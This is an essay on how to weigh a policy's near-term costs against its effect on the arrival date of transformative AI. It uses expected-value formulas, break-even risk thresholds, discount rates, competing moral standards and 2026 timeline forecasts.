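# How to Weigh Near-Term Costs Against Effects on the Timing of Transformative AI

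## What a timing effect is and how it enters a policy's balance

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but governments and companies can speed it up or delay it. For example, a law that halts data centre construction would probably delay it, while faster permits would probably bring it forward. A policy's timing effect is how many months or years earlier or later it makes transformative AI arrive.

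Such policies also have ordinary near-term costs, such as the investment and output a country loses in the first years of a halt. These costs are measured in money and appear in national accounts. A timing effect influences how soon people get new medicines and higher incomes, and how likely the technology's arrival is to end in catastrophe. These stakes are much larger and vaguer than the near-term costs, but anyone judging the policy has to compare both using a common measure.

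### What counts as transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

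- It can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology then drives a transition of this size.
- It can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in almost every field. A system without every human ability could still be transformative if it had superhuman skill in a few important sciences.

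Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the rough definition of the term misunderstood it. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it normally grows by 1 percent a year, raising that to 3 to 5 percent would cut its doubling time from about 70 years to between 14 and 23.

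No definition gives an exact date, though. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a launch date as a simplification, noting that there may instead be a long series of advances and deployments. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe work by the economist Ben Jones on how physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace of adoption would still hold back innovation even after the invention, if machine intelligence were unlimited.

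An evaluator has to choose a milestone and estimate when it would occur with the policy and when it would occur without it. The timing effect is the gap between those two dates, and it can differ between milestones. For example, a law against layoffs might hardly delay the first AI system able to do most office work, but it might be years longer before such systems actually do that work.

### Why the date can outweigh everything else

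More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and in far less time. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume a more extreme scenario, without arguing that it is likely. In it, cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including research, and economic growth speeds up enormously. They conclude that it matters both that humanity eventually gets such gains and that the gains come "soon enough" for people now alive to share in them.

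The second point is why delay matters. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might remove. That is about 5 million a month. Nobody knows how many of those deaths AI could prevent, or how quickly, but even a small share of them would far outweigh the costs of most regulations.

Faster development can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the chance of superintelligence destroying humanity is not very small, and they worry that developers who race each other will skimp on safety work. A delay could do far more good than harm if people use the extra time to lower that chance. If the time is wasted, the delay only adds to the losses. The timing effect can therefore be the largest item in a policy's balance and the one whose sign is hardest to determine.

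### Which policies move the date

Some policies directly target the date when transformative AI arrives. Amid calls in 2026 to slow frontier AI, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, listed four options. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), turns them into a formal model. The first is a temporary pause during which AI companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. In the group's example, these are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, compared with half at an unregulated company in Gan's scenario. The third requires companies to do their AI research with models that are nine months old. The fourth is a risk ceiling, which forbids any company from running more than, say, a 1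 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Gan distinguishes rules that fix how companies use their computing power from a ceiling on risk. Such rules also fix the dates of development, and the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling fixes the risk and allows whatever delay is needed to stay within it. Someone evaluating a pause can therefore estimate the delay fairly confidently, but the safety gain only roughly. The reverse is true for a ceiling, provided assessors can measure the risk at all.

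Many more policies change the date of transformative AI, though their supporters tend to argue for them on other grounds. Bostrom's examples are chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers, each of which he expects to slow AI somewhat. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, groups export controls on chips with transparency laws and data collection on jobs, as measures that keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction or show what is coming. A legislature could debate a data-centre tax in terms of electricity prices and revenue without mentioning its largest consequence, the delay to AI.

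Other policies tend to bring the date of transformative AI forward, such as faster permits for data centres and power plants, subsidies for chip factories, and public computing centres for researchers. Their supporters usually cite jobs or national competitiveness, but acceleration can also be the aim. In many cases in Bostrom's timing model, people now alive do best if AGI arrives earlier than it would by default.

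### Expected value

Nobody can know in advance whether the arrival of transformative AI will go well, so the evaluation must use probabilities. The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the arrival of transformative AI has only two possible outcomes. It has a 90 percent chance of going well, which is worth 100 units, and a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which is worth minus 500. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

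If a policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, the expected value rises to 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 500 = 52. The gain of 12 is 2 percentage points times 600, the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one. Below, "the value of avoiding catastrophe" means this difference, which includes both the harm of the catastrophe and the value of the good future it would have cut off.

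### The balance

The same logic gives a formula for the net value of a policy, compared with a world that is otherwise alike but lacks the policy:

**Net value = − C − (B × D) + (Δp × V) + S**

- *C* is the near-term cost: output, income or welfare lost in the first years, whatever happens later.
- *B* is the value of the postponed benefits for each year of waiting. It should already allow for the chance that the arrival goes badly and there are no benefits to postpone.
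- *D* is the delay in years. It is negative if the policy brings the date forward.
- *Δp* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. It is negative if the probability rises.
- *V* is the value of avoiding catastrophe.
- *S* stands for side effects, good or bad, that the other terms leave out.

All the terms except D and Δp must be in the same unit, whether dollars, lives or years of healthy life. The sizes of B and V depend on whose welfare counts and how heavily one discounts the future.

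Δp covers every source of catastrophe. Extra time may make the arrival of AI safer, but during that time the world remains exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and existing AI systems. If a year's delay cuts the risk from the transition by 0.5 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of other risk, Δp is 0.4 percentage points.

It is easy to double count effects in the last term, S. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire, and several of them belong in other terms of the formula. If the work moves to another country, D is smaller than it looked. If computing power piles up during the pause and causes a sudden jump afterwards, Δp is smaller and may turn negative. S covers the remaining effects, such as a powerful enforcement apparatus that pushes a society toward totalitarianism or, on the good side, a more serious effort to prepare for AGI.

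The table below applies the formula to two invented policies, in trillions of dollars. One is a halt that delays transformative AI by a year, and the other is a permit reform that brings it a year closer. In both cases, arrival a year earlier is worth $1 trillion, avoiding catastrophe is worth $1,000 trillion, and side effects are zero.

| | Halt (one year later) | Faster permits (one year earlier) |
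|---|---|---|
| Near-term effect | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Benefits postponed or brought forward | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Change in catastrophe risk | falls by 0.2 points: +2.0 | rises by 0.2 points: −2.0 |
| Net value | **+0.8** | **−0.9** |

For the permits, every term changes sign. The near-term effect is a gain because construction starts sooner, though a subsidy would still be a cost here. The benefits also come sooner, which counts as a gain because D is negative and the two minus signs cancel. The added risk counts against the policy.

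The halt passes even though its cost is certain and its benefit is improbable. It prevents a catastrophe in only 2 cases out of 1,000. In the other 998, the world gives up 1.2 trillion dollars and gets nothing for it. But preventing a catastrophe is worth 1,000 trillion dollars, so the halt's expected benefit is 2 trillion dollars, which is more than it costs.

A small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the year changes the risk by 0.1 points instead of 0.2, the halt has a net value of −0.2 trillion dollars and the permits +0.1 trillion. Faster permits can also reduce the total risk. Suppose that dangers unrelated to AI carry a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe every year until advanced AI ends them, and that hurrying adds only 0.1 points to the risk of the transition. Then the faster permits lower the total risk by 0.2 points, and their net value is 0.1 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.1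 trillion dollars. The largest term still comes from a small change in the probability of a very large loss, but it now favours speed.

### The break-even risk reduction

Δp is usually the term people know least about, so it helps to turn the question round and work out how large it would have to be. Set the net value to zero and solve:

**Break-even Δp = (C + B × D − S) / V**

For the halt in the table this gives 1.2 / 1,000, or 0.12 percentage points. Someone who believes that a year of extra time lowers the risk by more than that should favour the halt, and does not need to know by how much more. For the faster permits the formula gives −0.11 points, and the minus sign marks it as a tolerance: the reform is worth having as long as it raises the risk by less than 0.11 points. (Between 0.11 and 0.12 neither policy is worth adopting, because the halt costs a little more in the near term than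 the permits bring in.)

The threshold is directly or inversely proportional to each term in the formula. If V is ten times larger, the halt's threshold falls to 0.012 points. So two careful people can agree on every fact about a policy and still disagree about whether to support it.

We can roughly estimate the break-even point by counting only the 8.2 billion or so people now alive, leaving out money and side effects, and assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a year of delay would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, and only if AI could have prevented every death from the start. The delay would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about three quarters of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the required reduction would be less than a tenth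 of a percentage point. It would be smaller still if we also counted future generations.

One can also solve the formula for V. In Gan's scenario, a company first puts its computing power into safety research and then follows its normal path of development up to a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert one figure into the other, but 13 divided by 67 is about 0.19, so the delay is worthwhile if avoiding catastrophe is worth more than about a fifth of five years of one company's services. Almost anyone would accept that, but they may dispute the 67-point reduction in risk. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the model has no rival company that might carry on regardless. A dispute over this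 policy would therefore be about the probabilities, and a better estimate of what customers lose would hardly affect it.

### The order of the steps

The evaluator has to estimate the terms in order because they depend on one another. The moral standard and the discount rate come first, since B and V can't be measured without them. The evaluator then estimates D, the shift in the date after accounting for work that moves elsewhere, along with the policy's side effects. Once D is known, the evaluator can count the near-term losses and the postponed benefits, and then estimate how the extra or lost time changes the risk of catastrophe.

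The next step is to combine these parts. For people now alive, this can mean looking for the best launch date. For a society as a whole, it means valuing risk in terms of growth and income. The last two questions are whether to act now or wait for better evidence, and what to do if no one can foresee the long-run effects.

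## Choosing whose welfare counts and how to discount it

Suppose two evaluators agree that a halt on new data centres would lower the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. One is a total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare and counts future people in full. On assumptions explained below, she would accept a delay of up to five million years for that half point. The other works in a finance ministry and discounts benefits by 3 percent for each year they lie in the future. If he expects transformative AI to make life many times better, he would accept a delay of up to about two months. Any halt that a legislature is likely to debate falls between those figures, so whether it seems worthwhile depends on which standard is used.

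They disagree just as much about speeding up transformative AI. He would accept an extra half a percentage point of risk to get it a little over two months sooner, while she would refuse that risk even to get it a thousand years sooner.

### Only people alive today

The person-affecting view is the narrowest of the common standards. It judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. A policy that moves the date of transformative AI changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Before long it changes who is born, so hardly any future people would exist either way, and the view counts a child alive today but not her great-grandchildren. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that different choices lead to different sperm fertilising different eggs, and that there would typically be no future person whose welfare our choice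 affects.

Extinction is then bad because it cuts lives short. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003, and placed it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. That would make preventing extinction very important, but not enough to override everything else.

He then added that some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from radically better medicine, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. These people could each lose far more than 40 years of life to extinction, but they could lose just as much by dying of old age shortly before the medicine arrived. They therefore have strong reasons to want AI development to be both safe and fast. Which reason should prevail depends on numbers that a later section works through.

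The usual objection to counting only existing people comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only existing people count, the second war is about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought it many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Defenders of the view can reply that never being born harms nobody, since there is nobody to miss out. They can also care about extinction for other reasons, such as the end of every culture and of projects that people hoped others would carry on. Those reasons raise the value of avoiding catastrophe without counting the welfare of unborn people, but nobody has a good way to quantify them.

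### A government's residents, with later benefits discounted

Governments usually add up the costs and benefits to their residents in money and apply a discount rate. The British Treasury uses 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the values behind it:

**r = δ + L + μg = 0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 2.0) = 3.5 percent**

- *δ* is pure time preference, or impatience: welfare counts for less simply because it comes later.
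- *L* allows for catastrophes that could wipe out the benefit, and for the tendency of benefits to be largest when people are already well off.
- *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *μ* is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

At an annual discount rate of *r*, a benefit *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its full value today. A $1 trillion benefit that arrives in 50 years is worth $1 trillion today at 0 percent, $475 billion at 1.5 percent, and $228 billion at 3 percent. Over 500 years, even these modest positive rates remove almost all of the value, leaving $585 million at 1.5 percent and about $381,000 at 3 percent.

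Discounting also treats delay itself as a loss. If the benefit arrives in year 51 instead of year 50, its present value falls by about $7 billion at either positive rate. At 0 percent, its present value doesn't change, so a year's delay does harm only if people die while they wait or if humanity ends up with fewer good years in total.

The parts of the rate have different justifications. Only pure time preference treats later welfare as less important in itself. Many philosophers reject this because a death in 2150 seems as bad as a death now, and the research centre CETEx recommends that the Treasury set pure time preference to zero. The growth term is included because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to lives or health, so the Treasury has used a separate rate of 1.5 percent for health.

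The 3.5 percent discount rate already includes a catastrophe term. Anyone evaluating AI policy who uses that rate and also estimates the probability of catastrophe separately, as the formula for net value requires, counts some of the danger twice. Bostrom avoids this in his timing paper by modelling deaths directly and using the discount rate only for pure time preference. If AI merely lengthens life, discounting favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of the distant extra years more than that of the years people risk losing now. But it can favour an earlier launch if AI also makes life much better, because people are impatient to reach the better life.

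Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommends a discount rate of 3 percent for ordinary projects and 1.5 percent for "social insurance" projects, which pay off most when society is in severe trouble. Its examples include pandemic preparedness. HM Treasury commissioned the review, but its recommendations are not official policy.

The discount rate should depend on the effect being discounted, not on the policy that causes it. A halt intended to prevent an AI catastrophe looks like social insurance and faster permits look like an ordinary project, but the two policies move the same risk and the same benefits in opposite directions. The evaluator can discount changes in catastrophe risk at one rate and postponed income at another, as long as the same two rates apply to both policies.

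A deeper problem with using any fixed discount rate here is that the policy being evaluated would change what the rate should be. With Freeman and Groom's values, 1.5 percent growth adds about 1.9 percentage points to the rate. If transformative AI raised growth to 10 percent, the same term would add 12.5 points. Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects, which surely include transformative AI, and for effects more than 125 years away. This means estimating how well off people would be in each outcome and adding up their welfare directly.

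Official rates also change with governments. US guidance from 2003 set rates of 3 and 7 percent for agencies. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects in the late 2100s, according to the National Law Review. In early 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version (quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). Our $1 trillion in 50 years is worth $372 billion today at 2 percent, but $34 billion at 7 percent.

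Another choice is whether to count effects on people in other countries. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the 2023 guidance recommended a global point of view in setting the scope of an analysis, but a government may prefer to count only its own residents. This choice can change the result for AI. In the hypothetical halt from the previous section, the near-term cost is $0.2 trillion, the postponed benefits are $1 trillion and avoiding catastrophe is worth $1,000 trillion. Suppose all of the near-term cost falls on one country, but its residents account for only a quarter of the other two amounts. If the government counts only those residents, the break-even risk reduction rises from 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points, because the country bears all of the near-term cost but receives only a quarter of the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

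### Future people in full

A total utilitarian counts a life in the year 3000 or the year 3 million as much as one today. "Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) shows why, on this view, delaying technological development seems to lose an enormous amount of welfare, and why a small cut in existential risk still matters more than avoiding delay.

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" starts with the resources that go unused while humanity stays on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. So the supercluster could support about 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

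Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so the correct figure is about 3 × 10²⁸, a third of his. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also gives an estimate that assumes 10 billion biological humans per star. That makes 10²³ people, or about 32 trillion lives lost per second, which fits his statement that the loss is over ten trillion. A factor of three would not change either conclusion.

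With losses like these, it seems that nothing could be more urgent than faster technology. But a civilisation that destroys itself loses everything, while a civilisation that starts late loses only the time before it starts. Let *T* be the number of years for which the resources stay usable, *P* the probability that humanity gets to use them, and *v* the value of each year of use. The future is worth P × T × v. A delay of *D* years that raises the probability by Δp makes it worth (P + Δp) × (T − D) × v. The two are equal when

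**D = T × Δp / (P + Δp)**

Since a probability can't exceed 1, D is always at least T × Δp. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of delay. If that percentage point raises the chance of survival from 50 to 51 percent, it is worth 19.6 million years. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" is correct, and it is cautious because he takes galaxies to last for billions of years. He concludes that a total utilitarian can replace the rule of maximising utility with "Minimize existential risk!"

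(The phrase "astronomical waste" strictly means the cost of delay. Many writers use it for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes.)

The argument supports slowing AI only if doing so lowers the total risk, and the same ratio supports speeding AI up if that lowers the risk instead. The reduction must also last. A halt that only delays the same catastrophe by a year leaves P unchanged and gains one year of ordinary life.

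The ratio is also very sensitive to discounting. Bostrom says that some discounting wouldn't change his conclusion. That may be true of his claim that delay wastes enormous value, but not of how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, an endless future is worth as much as 1,000 undiscounted years, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about 10 years of delay. At 3 percent, the same reduction justifies four months.

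### Whether the end date moves too

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the stars burn out at a fixed time whatever humanity does, so a year lost at the start can't be recovered. The philosopher Toby Ord examines that kind of assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines all progress, in science, the economy, institutions and morals, happening a year earlier. Whether that does lasting good depends on whether humanity's end also comes earlier.

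For a simple example, take a future of four periods whose quality improves from 1 to 4, and shift progress by one period.

| | The end date stays fixed | The end date moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| One period sooner | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| One period later | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 |

If an asteroid or the dying sun ends history, faster progress replaces a poor period with a better one. But if an invention ends it, faster progress also brings that invention forward, so humanity skips a period without gaining a better one. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

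Discounting could justify speeding up progress even if doing so brings the end of humanity forward. People would get the good periods earlier, and at a high enough discount rate that outweighs the loss. Ord accepts the arithmetic but finds the justification troubling, since it works only by neglecting the people at the end. He doesn't say whether the end date is more likely to move with progress or stay fixed, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress.

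Unlike the change in Ord's thought experiment, an AI policy such as a chip subsidy brings forward one technology and leaves courts, treaties and safety research roughly where they were. Ord calls this differential progress and treats it as a separate question, because it can change how long humanity lasts as well as when things happen. So his result doesn't settle whether delaying AI is good or bad. It does show that a total utilitarian can't assume that delay is a loss. If the main threat to humanity arrives with the technology, a year of delay may take nothing away from humanity's future, or may even add a year to it.

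### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's ratio also depends on humanity surviving for a very long time once it has avoided the immediate danger. The philosopher David Thorstad questions that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth as much as four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

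If each century has value *v* and carries the same existential risk *r*, lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* adds *fv/r*. With *r* at 20 percent, a reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 centuries, or five years, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years. People who think existential risk is high and will stay high therefore have less reason to reduce it by a given amount now than people who think it is low.

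Assuming that later centuries are better raises the value of reducing risk only somewhat. Cutting a 20 percent risk to 18 percent is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century if value grows in proportion to time, 4.5 times if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5 times if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction.

The better reply is that the danger is temporary. If risk stays at 20 percent for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, the same cut is worth 16 centuries (one sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160, but his formula and table give 16). If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value drops to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1. Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. He is not convinced that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend enough on safety, or that settling other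 planets would help.

Thorstad explicitly leaves aside a further possibility, the one that matters most for timing policy: that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period. If a successful transition would permanently lower risk, his objection is much weaker. But anyone who believes this must also accept that waiting is dangerous. At a risk of 20 percent per century, or about 0.2 percentage points a year, a year's delay must make the transition at least 0.2 percentage points safer to break even.

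Other critics question the constant risk. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites an argument that the yearly risk may be at least ten times lower than the commonly used 0.1 percent. Even uncertainty about the yearly risk greatly changes the result. If we give equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 percent, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, and one percentage point is worth 55 years instead of 10. If we allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity lasts a billion years, that chance alone adds a million expected years and raises the value of one percentage point by another 10,000 years. The section on unforeseeable effects considers whether such small probabilities should carry so much weight. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors pushes the value of reducing risk well below leading estimates.

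The dispute matters less than it seems for short delays. Even at Thorstad's rate of five years of delay per percentage point of risk, a total utilitarian would favour a one-year halt that lowered total risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, leaving near-term costs aside. His objection is decisive only against policies that have large costs or barely change the risk.

### How far to rely on the long-term case

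Longtermism is, roughly, the view that the best thing we can do today is whatever most benefits people in the far future. It is relevant to AI timing because, if welfare matters equally whenever it occurs and AI could determine whether there is a far future, it would be strange to judge AI policy by its effect on the next thirty years of economic output.

With a billion years at stake, near-term costs and postponed benefits become too small to affect the evaluation. The result depends only on whether the policy raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has measured that effect. An evaluator who gets its sign wrong will recommend the wrong policy almost regardless of the near-term costs. Under a standard with smaller stakes, those costs at least limit how much a mistaken guess can justify.

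Longtermism can also demand a lot from people alive today. Thorstad notes that it seems to require them to spend much of their wealth on the future even while poverty and racial injustice continue, and that some readers will find this flatly impermissible. A longtermist can answer that people in 1900 would have been wrong to ignore us just because they had poor neighbours. I don't expect either side to persuade the other, and an evaluator doesn't have to settle the disagreement.

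### Consent, duty and priority

Every standard so far adds up welfare, but many people think an act can be wrong even if it increases the total. The clearest case is imposing a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas a company that launched a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be imposing that risk on eight billion people without asking most of them.

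Supporters of speed can reply that people who die of cancer during a pause didn't consent to it. The usual response is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. But a government that bans a technology stops other people from helping, which is closer to blocking an ambulance than to not calling one. On the other hand, the technology might kill everyone, and governments routinely restrict rescues that endanger bystanders.

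Neither side can get unanimous consent, so the lack of it can't serve as a veto. Concern for consent still counts against letting a few companies decide alone, and it can justify a limit on risk that no expected benefit may override. The AI Futures Project's example of such a limit, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, would hardly satisfy someone who cares about consent, since it allows a risk of about 11 percent a year.

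A government has also made commitments to its present citizens, such as pensions and protection from violence, that it hasn't made to people a thousand years from now. These commitments count against sacrificing citizens' income for a speculative gain in safety, and also against risking their lives for a speculative gain in income. An evaluator can account for these duties by setting a maximum near-term loss for any group, or by requiring that a policy compensate workers who lose their jobs.

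Priority to the worse off means giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Official appraisals already do this with money. Under the weights Freeman and Groom recommend, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the average income as for someone on the average. Bostrom argues that priority favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, sick or old have less to lose and less time to wait. However, that conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Someone who thinks a full life lasts about seventy years will be more concerned about the young, who risk losing most of theirs and have time to wait. Bostrom rejects this view on the grounds that AI could make later years as good as earlier ones.

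I think a more serious objection is that his argument leaves open who would receive the benefits. If new treatments reached poor countries decades after rich ones, the poor would bear the risk immediately but benefit much later, and giving priority to the worse off would support speed much less.

### Reporting results under several standards

An evaluator can calculate the break-even risk reduction under each standard and compare the results. The table does this for a one-year delay, leaving out near-term costs and side effects. Each threshold is one year divided by the value of the whole future, measured in years of life after transformative AI, except the threshold for people alive today, which uses the earlier estimate based on deaths.

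| Standard | What the future is worth | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion lives | up to 0.76 points |
| Residents, discounted at 3 percent | 33 years | up to 3 points |
| Residents, discounted at 1.5 percent | 67 years | up to 1.5 points |
| All people, 20 percent risk in every century | 500 years | up to 0.2 points |
| All people, a billion usable years | 1 billion years | up to 0.0000001 points |

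These thresholds are upper limits because life before transformative AI also has value, and because its arrival may go badly. If life afterwards is twice as good and there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold is about 1.2 percentage points at a 3 percent discount rate and 0.6 points at 1.5 percent. For a policy that brings the date forward by a year, the threshold is approximately the most risk the policy can add and still be worthwhile.

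The halt that lowers the risk by half a percentage point passes on both total utilitarian calculations. On the assumptions just given, it fails the government's standard at either discount rate, though only narrowly at 1.5 percent. If only people alive today count, it passes if AI could prevent less than about two thirds of deaths during the year. The result therefore depends on a moral choice, which readers can't see if a report gives only one of these results.

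Freeman and Groom would object to part of this, since they advise against testing several discount rates and want the Treasury to have a single rate for each level of risk and time horizon. That suits a ministry that has to rank hundreds of roads and hospitals consistently, but it makes less sense for a one-off decision about a technology that could change the growth rate itself. They also want the largest projects to get their own welfare analysis. For projects that affect several generations, they recommend reporting how the undiscounted net benefits are spread over time, which is useful here because it lets people discuss fairness between generations separately.

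It's better to keep the standards separate than to average them, for example with 90 percent weight on the official one and 10 percent on total utilitarianism. If the evaluator adds up welfare directly, the billion-year future is so large that even a tiny weight on it decides the result. It's also better to choose the standards before seeing the numbers and to say which of them the decision-maker is legally required to use. A short statement beside the table can cover consent and priority: who would bear the extra risk, who would die or lose income while waiting, and which of these people had any say.

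## Estimating how far a policy moves the date and what else it changes

Every threshold in the previous section assumed a one-year delay. A real law might instead cap chip purchases, or stop companies from using a new model in their own research for 90 days, and the evaluator has to estimate how many months of delay that would cause. She needs a default date, a way to convert lost computing power into lost time, and corrections for work that moves elsewhere or catches up later.

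### The default date

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. At roughly that point, an AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

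The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Other forecasters gave much later dates earlier in the year. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecasts in late July were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must also have robotic skills.

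| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI takes over AI research | likely in 2027 | November |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | April–May |

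These dates are more than twenty years apart. Differing definitions explain only part of the gap, since the AI Futures Project's second milestone is similar to the Institute's. The two groups also disagree about the evidence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than short-timeline forecasts implied. Even thezvi, who agrees with the AI Futures Project about the direction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below half.

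Forecasts also move quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little. By November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had gone from about 2030 to 2027. (A later section looks at how earlier forecasts turned out.)

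The evaluator needs the gap between the arrival dates with and without the policy more than the dates themselves, and an error in the default date shifts both. But the default matters because a policy can't delay something that arrives before it takes effect. Suppose a law takes effect in 2028. The evaluator estimates a 40 percent chance that transformative AI arrives before then, in which case the delay is zero. She estimates a 40 percent chance that it arrives in the few years after that, when the law would delay it by seven months, and a 20 percent chance that it arrives much later, when companies would have made up all but two months of the delay. The expected delay is 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2 months.

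An analyst should choose a milestone that matches the benefits and dangers she wants to count. She may need to estimate one delay for the danger, which could begin inside a company's laboratory, and another for the medicines and income, which come only after trials and adoption.

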